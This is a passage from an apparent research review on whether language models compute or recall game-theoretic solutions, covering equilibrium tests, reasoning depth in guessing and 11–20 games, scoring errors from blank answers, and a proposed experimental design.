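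Nie and colleagues report that the same model has perfect accuracy on textbook games, so they conclude that it was recalling those answers. Recall is the most likely explanation, but textbook games also tend to have simpler payoffs, and the textbook result is reported only in a sentence and a figure. The prompt for the random games required the probabilities in a strict format, which left little room to work through the problem. The untrained model might have solved more of these games if it had been able to think first.

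Training taught the model something it could use on new games. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of a game, the trained model's average score changed by only 0.02 to 0.05, so it had not simply learned to favour certain positions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also reached 61% on 5×5 games after the same kind of training.

However, the trained model would play worse than the 61% suggests, because that figure uses the best of four attempts, and identifying the best one requires calculating the exploitability of all four. On its first attempt, the model solved 33% of 5×5 games, compared with 28% for the maximin rule, and at 6×6 it did slightly worse than the rule. With only 50 games of each size, these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the model learned to compute mixed equilibria is strong for 2×2 games, where it solved every game, but much weaker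 for the largest games.

Nie and colleagues also trained copies without showing them any solutions by rewarding answers with low exploitability. Copies from three runs of this training scored 58%, 40% and 14% at 5×5 on the best of four attempts, an average of 37%.

### Small games hidden in large ones

The trained model almost always failed on 12×12 games. The cause might have been the length of the prompt, the need to write 12 probabilities for each player, or the game itself. To find out, Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables.

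Researchers added nine rows and nine columns to a 3×3 game without changing its equilibrium. The new rows always pay the row player less than the original rows, so a sensible row player never uses them. In the original rows, the new columns pay the row player more than any original column does, so a column player who expects the original rows never uses the new columns. Ruling out these dominated actions leaves only the original 3×3 game.

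| What the trained model saw | Solved, best of four |
|---|---|
| 3×3 game with irrelevant text, as long as a 12×12 prompt | 83% |
| 3×3 game hidden by dominated actions in a 12×12 table | 95% |
| The same 3×3 block inside an otherwise random 12×12 table | 6% |
| Ordinary random 12×12 game | 1% |

The model can evidently read a prompt of this length and write 12 probabilities for each player, so neither task explains why it fails on ordinary 12×12 games. It also can't have succeeded just by recognizing a familiar 3×3 block, because the random tables contained the same block. The most likely remaining explanation is that an ordinary 12×12 game has many more actions worth considering, and the model can't balance them all.

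The test is weaker evidence that the model reasons about dominance. The extra rows contain unusually low numbers and the extra columns unusually high ones, so a model could learn to ignore them on sight. The random tables lack this pattern, so the comparison can't show whether the model uses this shortcut or works out what each player would rule out.

The study also does not show the effect of model size. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, without training it on the games, and it solved about 1% of them. But only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so we can infer almost nothing about its ability from that score. They did not test any of the leading reasoning models.

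### Familiar games with new names or payoffs

Georgousis and colleagues start from famous games and change one feature at a time. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4 each, two who defect get 2 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the other with 1. They compare this with a stag hunt, in which two players who cooperate get 6 each and a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 4, so the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. They also swap the names of the actions, calling them "stag" and "hare" in the prisoner's dilemma and "cooperate" and "defect" in the stag hunt.

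Two of the published tables seem to have swapped labels. The one labeled as the renamed prisoner's dilemma has many scores of 96, or 6 points in each of 16 rounds, but two cooperating players can earn only 64 in that game. The table below corrects for this and shows average points over 16 rounds against another copy of the same model, with simple strategies for comparison.

| Player | Dilemma, usual names | Dilemma, stag-hunt names | Stag hunt, dilemma names | Stag hunt, usual names |
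|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Both always defect | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama were already cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 64. Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 as a sign that the models noticed the new incentives and switched to cooperation, but a player who kept cooperating without looking at the payoffs would get the same scores. Both models did respond to their opponent's moves, since they stopped cooperating within about three rounds against a program that always defected. Comparing the two games' scores can't show whether they also considered the payoffs.

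Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking is the better example of a model that responds to payoffs, although the study describes it as less stable. It mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma under either set of names and cooperated much more in the stag hunt. The names also seem to have affected its choices in the stag hunt, although its scores there varied a great deal between runs. DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected in all four versions.

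In the altered rock-paper-scissors game, many models stayed close to equal mixing, as one would expect from recall. The researchers treat a shift towards the action with the higher payoff as a sign of real adaptation. But the equilibrium moves towards scissors, so a model that played more paper would appear to adapt while moving away from the solution. The researchers also limited answers to 50 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the step-by-step reasoning they requested in some prompts.

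Remembered associations can also pull a model away from equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models each play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against itself. When the models answered without reasoning, Llama 3 70B and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round, although the prompt told them mutual defection was the equilibrium. The smaller Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

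Removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs did not end this cooperation, but replacing the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels did. Step-by-step reasoning also moved the three larger models most of the way to defection, so even a little reasoning can weaken the effect of the wording.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the wording suppresses equilibrium play in models that are capable of it. Their other experiment, on 48 random 2×2 games with neutral labels, doesn't support that conclusion, because removing the wording did not reveal a general ability to solve games. Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games, Qwen 2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none. The larger model therefore did better in the Qwen family but worse in the Llama family.

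These percentages depend on how often each player used each action, which is a looser standard than exploitability. In matching pennies, a player who alternates between heads and tails matches the equilibrium frequencies exactly, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every time.

### Current models on unfamiliar games

The most recent reasoning models do much better. In Shadarevian and colleagues' newly generated card games, the five leading models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal to an exact equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

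The researchers also checked individual decisions, counting a decision as correct if no other action would have earned more against equilibrium play. The leading models' share of correct decisions fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest, while the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra made the correct decision 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time in each third. However, the researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games, because the others were too large to solve exactly.

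A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium. Someone who always shows heads in matching pennies breaks even against an opponent who mixes equally, but loses every round to one who has noticed the habit. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models did not usually randomise as an equilibrium player would, and that the strongest almost always gave the same answer. An opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the leading models' departures from equilibrium, but this estimate assumes that these models play the equilibrium in all their other decisions.

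*Do Language Models Mix?* shows that models can work out a game's equilibrium and still play far from it. It uses a version of matching pennies in which one of the row player's prizes is up to eight times the base prize. At equilibrium, the row player still chooses each action half the time, because the row player's mix depends only on the column player's prizes. With the largest prize, all six models chose the action that could win it in at least 95% of replies, much as people do. A column player who expected this could earn about a third more than at equilibrium. Yet in all 28 sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model had worked out the equilibrium probabilities before settling on one action.

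Part of the difficulty is the act of randomising. When simply told to choose one action with a stated probability other than one half, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier action every time. With a random-number tool, all six models followed the stated probabilities closely. In the game itself, an opponent could still earn about 4–14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six, mostly because those models didn't always use the tool.

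Shadarevian and colleagues' games were new, so the models could not have remembered solutions to them, though they could have used general knowledge of card play. If the models had mainly been applying what they knew about poker, the differences between them might be clearest in the games most like it. The researchers found no such relation when they measured similarity to two simple forms of poker that game theorists often study. The models' ranking also stayed almost the same in six further games built with the same software, including a board game, a market and a negotiation.

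The effect of thinking time also suggests, though less clearly, that the models compute a solution rather than recall one. The researchers ran four models at low and high effort on identical deals, and each model won more chips at high effort, by between 0.06 and 0.53 per game. Extra thinking should do little for a model that is only recalling an answer. But the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

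These results are strong evidence against the claim that models only recall solutions. So are the results from the Ring 11–20 game, where some current models followed an unfamiliar sequence of best responses for nine steps. Reasoning models also had an advantage on new games before this year. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), o1 estimated the payoffs of 121 games more accurately than standard models, though still far from perfectly.

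### How much of the improvement is recall

Recall could explain much of the improvement with size among older and smaller models in famous games. Those models did poorly when the payoffs were random and the labels neutral, and larger models were not reliably better. Recall's share of the improvement is hard to measure. It would require testing several sizes of one model family on pairs of games with the same payoffs, one famous and one disguised. If the larger models improved only on the famous version, recall would be the cause.

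The leading models of 2026 play well in games that didn't exist when their developers trained them, so remembered solutions can't be the main explanation for their performance. Teo's claim that models retrieve a level of reasoning to suit the type of game may still describe how they behave when they answer quickly, but it doesn't account for these results.

The leading models differ from the weaker ones in training and thinking time as well as, presumably, size, so comparing them doesn't show that size produced the ability to compute. Nie and colleagues' 9B model went from solving 34% of random 2×2 games to solving all of them after about four hours of training on a single processor, with no increase in size.

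## What else could explain the gains

Training raised the scores of Nie and colleagues' 9B model without changing its size, but someone who saw only the scores could have credited the gain to size. To credit a gain to size, an experimenter has to compare models that share their training, prompt, numerical precision, thinking time and scoring. To credit a gain to thinking time, the experimenter has to use the same weights throughout and confirm that the model used the extra tokens. Most comparisons in earlier sections let at least one of these factors vary, and any of them can produce a trend by itself.

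### Training, distillation and precision

Developers train their models on different text and by different methods, and even one developer's models can behave very differently from one release to the next. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of about the same size, cooperated in all of them. The formula that links defections to average depth in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would give the older model a τ of about 2 and the newer one a τ of 0. The newer model had probably just become more cooperative, but the drop in τ would make it seem to reason about two steps less deeply.

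Training can also matter more than size within a model family. In Teo's public goods game, instruction tuning changed first-round contributions more than any other setting did. The estimated effect of size was a twelfth as large and could have been due to chance. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on recorded hide-and-seek games labelled with the action to take, and its score as the seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. Without this training, the 3B version outscored the 72B version by only 8 points.

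Distillation means training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. It can hide an effect of size, because a small model picks up answers it would not have found on its own. It can also make size appear to matter when only the larger model is distilled. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) includes a 7B-parameter Qwen 2.5 model without distillation and a 32B model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If the 32B model negotiates better, the cause could be its size or R1's text. Jia and colleagues tested six models distilled from R1, with 1.5B to 70B parameters, but the largest is a Llama model and the next largest is a Qwen model, so they differ in family as well as size.

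Researchers with limited memory often run their largest models at the lowest precision. In the negotiation study, Qwen 2.5 72B ran at four bits and the distilled 32B model at eight. This can make a larger model score below a smaller one. On the health questions in *LifeAgentBench* (2026), Qwen 2.5 14B scored 38.4% at four bits, below the 7B model's 40.5%, but 51.5% at eight bits. Low precision may also explain why Teo's 3B model seemed to reason ten steps deep. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found only small differences between full and reduced precision in how well models infer an opponent's strategy. The 32B version of Qwen3 did best on average there, but the ranking of the 8B and 14B versions varied from test to test.

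### Answer format and arithmetic

A test can measure a model's strategic reasoning only if the model understands the rules, calculates correctly and answers in the required format. If smaller models make more formatting errors than larger ones, measured depth will rise with size even when only the formatting improves.

The required form of answer can also change which action a model chooses. Xie and colleagues had the same models either give an action alone or first estimate the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and work out a best reply. The longer form raised GPT-5.4's score as the hider by 9.0 points per match against one opponent. It lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's score as the seeker by 26.8 points against an opponent that repeats a winning action and switches after a loss, though the older Qwen runs also differed in other ways. A comparison that uses only one form could therefore overstate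 or understate the difference between two models.

Arithmetic causes a similar problem. In the asymmetric guessing game, a level-3 player has to multiply several times and apply limits to reach 112.5. A model that reasons correctly about the other player but multiplies wrongly gives a number that matches no level, and the estimation treats it as noise. Larger models and longer thinking can both reduce such errors, so better arithmetic can be mistaken for deeper strategic reasoning.

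### Preferences, wording and chance

A model's attitude to risk can also change its apparent depth. In the 11–20 game, suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance the opponent will ask for 20. Asking for 19 earns 21 on average, but nine times out of ten it earns only 19. A cautious player may prefer a certain 20. A researcher will then record a depth of zero, even though the player has thought carefully about the opponent. If developers train their newer models to be more cautious, those models will look shallower.

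The wording of a prompt can affect small and large models differently. Teo found that smaller models contributed more under competitive than cooperative wording, while larger models did the opposite. An experimenter who used only competitive wording could therefore find that first contributions fall towards equilibrium as models get larger, even though Teo found no clear effect of size overall. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o's strategic reasoning looked stronger when the prompt gave it a female identity instead of a male one, even though the payoffs were the same.

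Many studies also run too few trials to detect modest differences. If a model truly chooses an action half the time, its observed rate over 30 trials can easily fall anywhere from 32% to 68%. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes nearly 400 trials per model. Testing several games also makes false trends more likely. Three equally good models will score in order of size one time in six by chance, so across five games there is a 60% chance that this happens at least once.

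### Blank answers that became strategies

The most detailed account of scoring errors comes from Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun, who corrected their own study. They first posted it in March 2026, and in the corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, they checked its results against the raw transcripts. The study covers 1,855 games among seven models, including a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an auction.

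The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often reached the limit before it answered. The program that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without warning. The table shows how often this happened and how the result looked.

| Game | Move filled in | Share of Kimi K2's moves | Apparent behaviour |
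|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1 | 99.5% | Never bluffs |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Exploits cooperative opponents |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 88.8% | Bids exactly at equilibrium |

GPT-5-mini had the same problem in 86% of its moves in the bluffing game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" in the first version, but they have now withdrawn that claim and the rest of the model's profile.

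The false moves also exaggerated the decline in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation seemed to fall from 90% in the first two rounds to 76% in rounds 9 and 10. Over the same period, blank answers, which were counted as defections, rose from 82 to 239 out of 1,600. Among real answers, cooperation fell only from 94.5% to 89.4%, and it stayed at 89.5% in the last five rounds.

Easy wins against opponents that weren't really playing also raised other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. The gap between the best and worst ratings was 626 points as recorded, but only 136 among the five models with enough real answers. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at this game and skill at judging a partner's confidence. Only four models have usable data for both, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun now say they can't tell from their data whether the two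 skills are related.

A second error concerned the equilibrium of the bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4 points and a wrong challenge costs 2. If p is the chance that a claim is a bluff, a challenge earns

4p − 2(1 − p)

on average, which is zero at p = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and nobody else does. The bluff rate is therefore 2/3 among players with a 1, 2 or 3, and 1/3 among all players.

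The first version used a target bluffing rate of 0.340 for players with a 1, 2 or 3, based on payoffs that the game didn't use. The recorded rate ended at 0.344, so the models seemed to be converging on equilibrium. However, the recorded rate included filled-in moves, which were never bluffs and pulled it down. Among real answers, the rate was 0.57 in the first two rounds, 0.64 in the next two and 0.52 in the last two, so it did not converge on either the old target or the correct one.

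Missing data caused the third error. The researchers had described the bluffing game in three ways to test whether wording mattered. Their analysis program read each game's history from a part of the log that was missing for the two reworded descriptions. It therefore reported a bluff rate of 0 for both, and the researchers concluded in the first version of the paper that rewording had eliminated bluffing. The corrected rates are very different.

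| Model | Original wording | Formal wording | Minimal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

Rewording didn't change Claude Haiku's rate but raised GPT-4o mini's about eightfold. The cause is unclear because the reworded versions dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the range of allowed claims each round.

Every prisoner's dilemma game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never told the models this. Backward induction from a known last round therefore didn't apply, although the first version compared the models' cooperation with it. High cooperation in round 15 doesn't show that the models failed to look ahead.

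Even the corrected data show little about strategic reasoning. Bluff rates ranged from 11% for GPT-4o mini to 73% for Claude Haiku, but a fixed bluff rate for each language model predicted its new choices at least as well as the equilibrium and quantal response models. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 (88%) than with a 1 (50%), the opposite of the equilibrium pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the corrected estimates of choice precision still use the wrong payoffs.

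### Why reasoning models are especially exposed

A reasoning model may reach its token limit while still thinking, before it gives an answer, whereas a standard model that writes a short answer rarely reaches the limit. This is most likely to happen to a reasoning model in harder games, at greater depths and at higher effort, where its answers are most important for a study of depth.

The direction of the error depends on the move that the program fills in. If a share f of the answers is blank and the program fills in the equilibrium action, the recorded rate of equilibrium play is

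(1 − f) × (rate among real answers) + f

Suppose a model plays the equilibrium in 40% of the answers it gives at every level of effort, but leaves 0%, 10% and 30% of answers blank at low, medium and high effort. If the program fills in the equilibrium action for each blank, the model's recorded rate rises from 40% to 46% and then 58%, though its reasoning is no better. If the program fills in a wrong action instead, the rate falls from 40% at low effort to 28% at high effort, which looks like overthinking. Discarding the blanks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining answers probably come from easier cases.

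Other studies handle this better. Xie and colleagues counted how often GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, ran out of tokens when playing the hider. It did so in 3, 4 and 10 out of 1,000 decisions at low, medium and high effort, too few to affect the results much. Zhang and Sarkar allowed 8,192 tokens and marked unanswered trials as wrong, so that a model couldn't improve its score by not answering. No model left more than 0.7% of trials unanswered.

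Unreadable answers can also distort results for standard models. In a version of Teo's public goods game, players could pay to punish each other, and the program recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. Teo argues that this hardly affects the measured link between a player's contribution and the punishment received. But if a fifth of the answers become zeros at random, the slope of that link shrinks by a fifth. If small models give more unreadable answers, that alone will make their slopes look flatter.

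### A design that would separate the causes

An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing one model family, trained the same way at every size, with several fixed thinking budgets for each size. The final answer should have its own token allowance, so that long thinking can't use up the tokens needed for it. Blank and unreadable answers should have their own column in the results.

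The games should be new and have a distinct action for each depth. They could be modeled on the Ring 11–20 game, in which each best response moves back three places around a circle of ten numbers. Because 3 and 10 have no common factor greater than 1, the best responses reach all ten numbers before repeating, whereas steps of four would reach only five. A program could vary the step and the size of the circle, then choose payoffs that make each step a best response.

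Each game also needs a control task with the same arithmetic but no opponent. For the Ring game, the prompt could describe a machine with its dial set to 20. The machine pays the number entered, plus 10 if the number is 3 below the dial, or plus 3 if it is 7 above. The model has to find the number that pays most, move the dial there, and do this six times in total. The answer is 12, which is also what a level-6 player would choose.

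Suppose accuracy in the game rises from 40% in a small model to 80% in a large one. If accuracy in the control task also rises, from 45% to 85%, better calculation probably explains the gain. But if both models score about 90% in the control task, the large model must be better at turning a description of its opponents into the right calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which miscounted steps more often than it miscalculated them, would probably do well in the control task.

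Existing studies meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Studies that meet it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One family at several sizes | Teo; Bin Tareaf; Xie and colleagues | The first two use famous games, and Xie and colleagues combine runs made under different conditions |
| Same weights at several budgets | Khaleti and colleagues; Shadarevian and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Only Khaleti and colleagues fix the number of tokens |
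| New games with a distinct action for each depth | Zhang and Sarkar | One model per developer, at one reasoning setting |
| Invalid answers reported separately | Pechon-Elkins and Chun; Zhang and Sarkar; Xie and colleagues | Pechon-Elkins and Chun have too few real answers from some reasoning models |
| Control task without an opponent | None in full | Xie and colleagues come close, but with only one model |

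Xie and colleagues came closest to testing the last condition when they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules. Its probabilities were within 0.001 of the correct ones at 96.3% of 54 decision points. Khaleti and colleagues' auction is also close to a control task, because the prompt supplies the chance of winning with each bid. The 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 did equally well in the auction when they could think freely, so simple calculation is unlikely to explain differences between these sizes in other games under the same condition.

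The full design would not be much larger than existing experiments. Testing four model sizes at four reasoning budgets and nine depths, using 50 differently worded prompts, each with a game and a control task, would require 14,400 answers. Zhang and Sarkar collected about 12,800.

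## When deeper reasoning earns more and when it earns less

A model that reasons six steps deep can earn less than one that stops at two, because payoffs depend on how deeply the other players reason. The guesses in Nagel's first round averaged 36.73. In a large group with that average, the winning number is about 24.5. The table shows how far the guess at each depth of reasoning is from that number.

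| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

The second step brings the player 6.5 closer to the winning number. The third takes her 7.4 further away, which leaves her slightly worse off than someone who took only one step. Playing the equilibrium is almost as bad as not thinking about the others at all. (Only the closest player wins, so even a distance of 2.3 doesn't guarantee the prize.)

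### The best depth in a mixed group

The rule that the best depth is k + 1 assumes that all opponents reason k steps. Real groups are mixed, so the best choice depends on the whole distribution of depths. In the 11–20 game, for example, we can calculate what each request would have earned against Arad and Rubinstein's human players. A request of 17 would have earned 17 shekels plus a 30% chance of the 20-shekel bonus, because 30% of people asked for 18.

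| Request | Steps | Share of people | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 6% | 14.2 |

Asking for 17 earns slightly more than asking for 16, even though 17 is the most common request and 16 is one step beyond it. Almost as many people ask for 18 as for 17, and a player who asks for 17 instead of 16 gives up one shekel less.

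Reasoning too far costs more here than not reasoning at all. A player who asks for 20 earns 3 shekels less than the best request would, while one who reasons five steps earns almost 7 less. Gao and colleagues, and Kader and Lee, found models that asked for 19 or 20. Those models seemed to reason shallowly, but against these people their requests would have earned only a little less than the best one.

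Skilled human players seem to know when to stop reasoning further. In a guessing-game experiment by the economist David Gill and his co-authors, people with better judgment reasoned at higher levels but chose 0 less often.

### How close models come to the winning number

The most useful comparison of models with people in the guessing game is *Strategizing with AI*, by Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025). They gave five models 16 set-ups from earlier experiments with people, repeating each set-up 50 times. The prompt stated the number of players and the multiplier, and described the opponents, for instance as undergraduates or as the audience of a game theory conference. It did not mention a prize, and the models got no feedback.

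The paper gives the human average for four of the 18-player set-ups, so we can calculate the winning number and compare it with each model's average guess.

| Opponents | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, ×1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, ×2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
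| First-year students, ×2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory audiences, ×2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models nearly always guessed lower than people, but Alekseenko and colleagues never had them play against people, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have won. Two popular accounts of the study draw opposite conclusions without results from such games. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often play "too smart" and lose. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, writes that they often outperform people.

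The results in the table are more mixed. Averaged over the four set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4's mean guess was 3.2 away from the winning number, and those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini were 5 to 6 away. The average human guess was 10.5 away. These four models would therefore have guessed closer than a typical person, though not necessarily closer than the best of 17 people. Llama 4 Maverick fits the "too smart" description, with an average distance of 12.2. The other models often guessed too high instead. In nine of the 20 cases, the model's guess was above the winning number, which means it reasoned too few steps for that group.

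Tests like this would be stronger if they scored models against individual human choices. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does so with recorded plays of the two-thirds game and notes that most earlier work had language models play against each other.

### Do models adjust to the opponents described?

All five models guessed lower when the prompt described more sophisticated opponents, but only two lowered their guesses by about the right amount. The winning number is 6.9 lower among the game theory audiences than among the first-year students. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its guess by 5.2 and GPT-4o by 5.6, while GPT-4o mini lowered its guess by only 2.2, and Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by more than 15. Gemini and Llama seem to have assumed that people who know the theory will play the equilibrium, although game theorists usually don't.

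The prompt also makes these adjustments hard to interpret, because it described the models as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 in a group with high scores on a cognitive reflection test and 27.9 in a group with low scores. It may have formed different beliefs about the opponents, or it may have been playing a clever character in the first group and a careless one in the second. An experimenter could separate these explanations by describing the opponents without describing the model's own abilities.

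Alekseenko and colleagues also ran the 16 set-ups on five sizes of Llama, from 1B to 405B parameters. In the same four set-ups, the average distance from the winning number was 36.4 at 1B, 24.3 at 3B, 29.6 at 8B, 15.1 at 70B and 6.2 at 405B. The 405B model guessed 17.8 lower against the game theory audiences than against the first-year students, while the 70B model guessed 2.4 lower.

These results add some evidence on the effect of size above 32B, where there was little. In the two-thirds game against undergraduates, the guess fell from 34.1 at 70B to 17.7 at 405B, or from about 0.9 to 2.6 steps of reasoning by the usual formula. The larger model guessed below the winning number but was closer to it than the smaller model. However, this is the most famous game of its kind, so recall could explain much of the change. Meta also released the five model sizes across more than one generation,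 so they may differ in more than size.

### What people expect of a machine

People may reason differently when they know that their opponents are language models, which would change the best depth for both sides. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

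Eleven students chose 0 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Six of them said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. Both groups overestimated the models, which had each chosen 50, the level-0 guess.

This mistake didn't hurt the students' results. If two of three players choose 50, the third wins with any number from 0 to 49. A guess of 0, for instance, brings the average down to 33.3 and the winning number to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The same mistake would hurt them in a larger group. If four of five players choose 50 and the fifth chooses 0, the winning number is 26.7, so the fifth player loses.

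A model playing against people also has to account for how they expect it to play. If two people each guess 29, the model can hit the winning number exactly by choosing 16.6. If they each guess 23 because they know they are playing against a model, it should choose 13.1 instead.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The students always played against people before they played against models, so some may have guessed lower the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the relevant game against people was the first game played. Without that session, the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and could be due to chance. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, found a similar pattern. People competing against others who had an AI adviser overestimated the AI and reasoned at higher levels in response.

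### Setting the depth by prompt

In an early attempt to make models reason more deeply, the payoff from depth depended on the opponent. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in games where players try to guess 0.8 of the average, using the program described earlier that has the model predict its opponents first. GPT-4 showed a depth of 0.25 in the first round when asked directly for a number. The depth rose to 1.18 with one layer of prediction and to 1.89 with two.

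One player then faced four opponents for 10 games of 10 rounds. If all five played equally well, each would win about 20% of the rounds.

| Opponents | GPT-4 asked directly | One layer of prediction | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly | 43% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-4 with one layer | 4% | 52% | 60% |

The first layer made a large difference. The second seemed to help against opponents who also predicted others (from 52% to 60%) and to hurt slightly against those who didn't (from 82% to 77%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the player with two layers was overthinking against the simpler opponents, which fits the k + 1 rule. But these differences are only eight and five rounds in 100, so chance could explain both.

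The first-round guesses also show no harm from the second layer. An opponent with a depth of 0.25 guesses about 47. Against four such opponents, the player with one layer guessed 38.4 when the winning number was 36.4, and the player with two layers guessed 32.8 when it was 35.5. Both would have won easily. When only the closest guess counts, an extra step does no harm unless it leaves an opponent closer to the winning number.

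The researchers also gave one layer of prediction to the older GPT-3.5. Averaged over six kinds of GPT-4 opponent, it won 29% of rounds, while GPT-4 answering directly won 18%. A weaker model that considered its opponents could do better than a stronger one that answered directly. Both models are long out of date, and current ones often predict their opponents without a program that makes them do so.

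### Safe play and exploiting play

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can avoid having to judge the opponent by playing an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does. In Georgousis and colleagues' altered rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock for 3 points, the equilibrium mix averages exactly 0 against any opponent.

The drawback is that this player also averages 0 against a weak opponent. If the opponent still plays each action equally often, always playing paper would earn 0.67 a round, which the safe player gives up. But always playing paper is easy to exploit in turn, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins 1 point every round. The gamble pays only if the player is more than 60% sure that the opponent is still mixing equally:

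0.67q − (1 − q) > 0 when q > 0.6

A player can also choose a strategy in between. If she plays paper in a quarter of the rounds, chosen at random, and the equilibrium mix in the rest, she gains 0.17 a round against the weak opponent and loses at most 0.25 a round against a clever one. She can start there and shift further towards paper as evidence builds that the opponent is not adapting.

In the two-person guessing game, deeper reasoning can only help, because the safe choice of 0 is also a best reply to every opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify their models' 500 explanations in two-player set-ups, and none included the point that 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent does. The models' average guesses against first-year students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0, which would beat a typical student's guess of 35.6 but lose to anyone who chose 0.

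Outside two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium usually offers no such protection. In the 11–20 game, a player who uses the equilibrium mix earns 20 on average if the opponent does the same, but only 16.75 if the opponent always asks for 15 or less. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 whatever the opponent does. Against Arad and Rubinstein's human players, the equilibrium mix would have earned about 20.3 on average, compared with 23.0 from always asking for 17. In a guessing game with many players, the equilibrium choice of 0 doesn't guarantee any payoff.

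The same distinction determines whether a deeper player's gain comes out of the shallower player's payoff. In the 11–20 game, a player who undercuts the opponent by one shekel collects the bonus, but the opponent still gets what they asked for. In rock-paper-scissors, every point the deeper player gains comes from the opponent. Kader and Lee's worry about people who rely on weaker models is therefore most serious when, for example, people trade against each other or divide a fixed sum.

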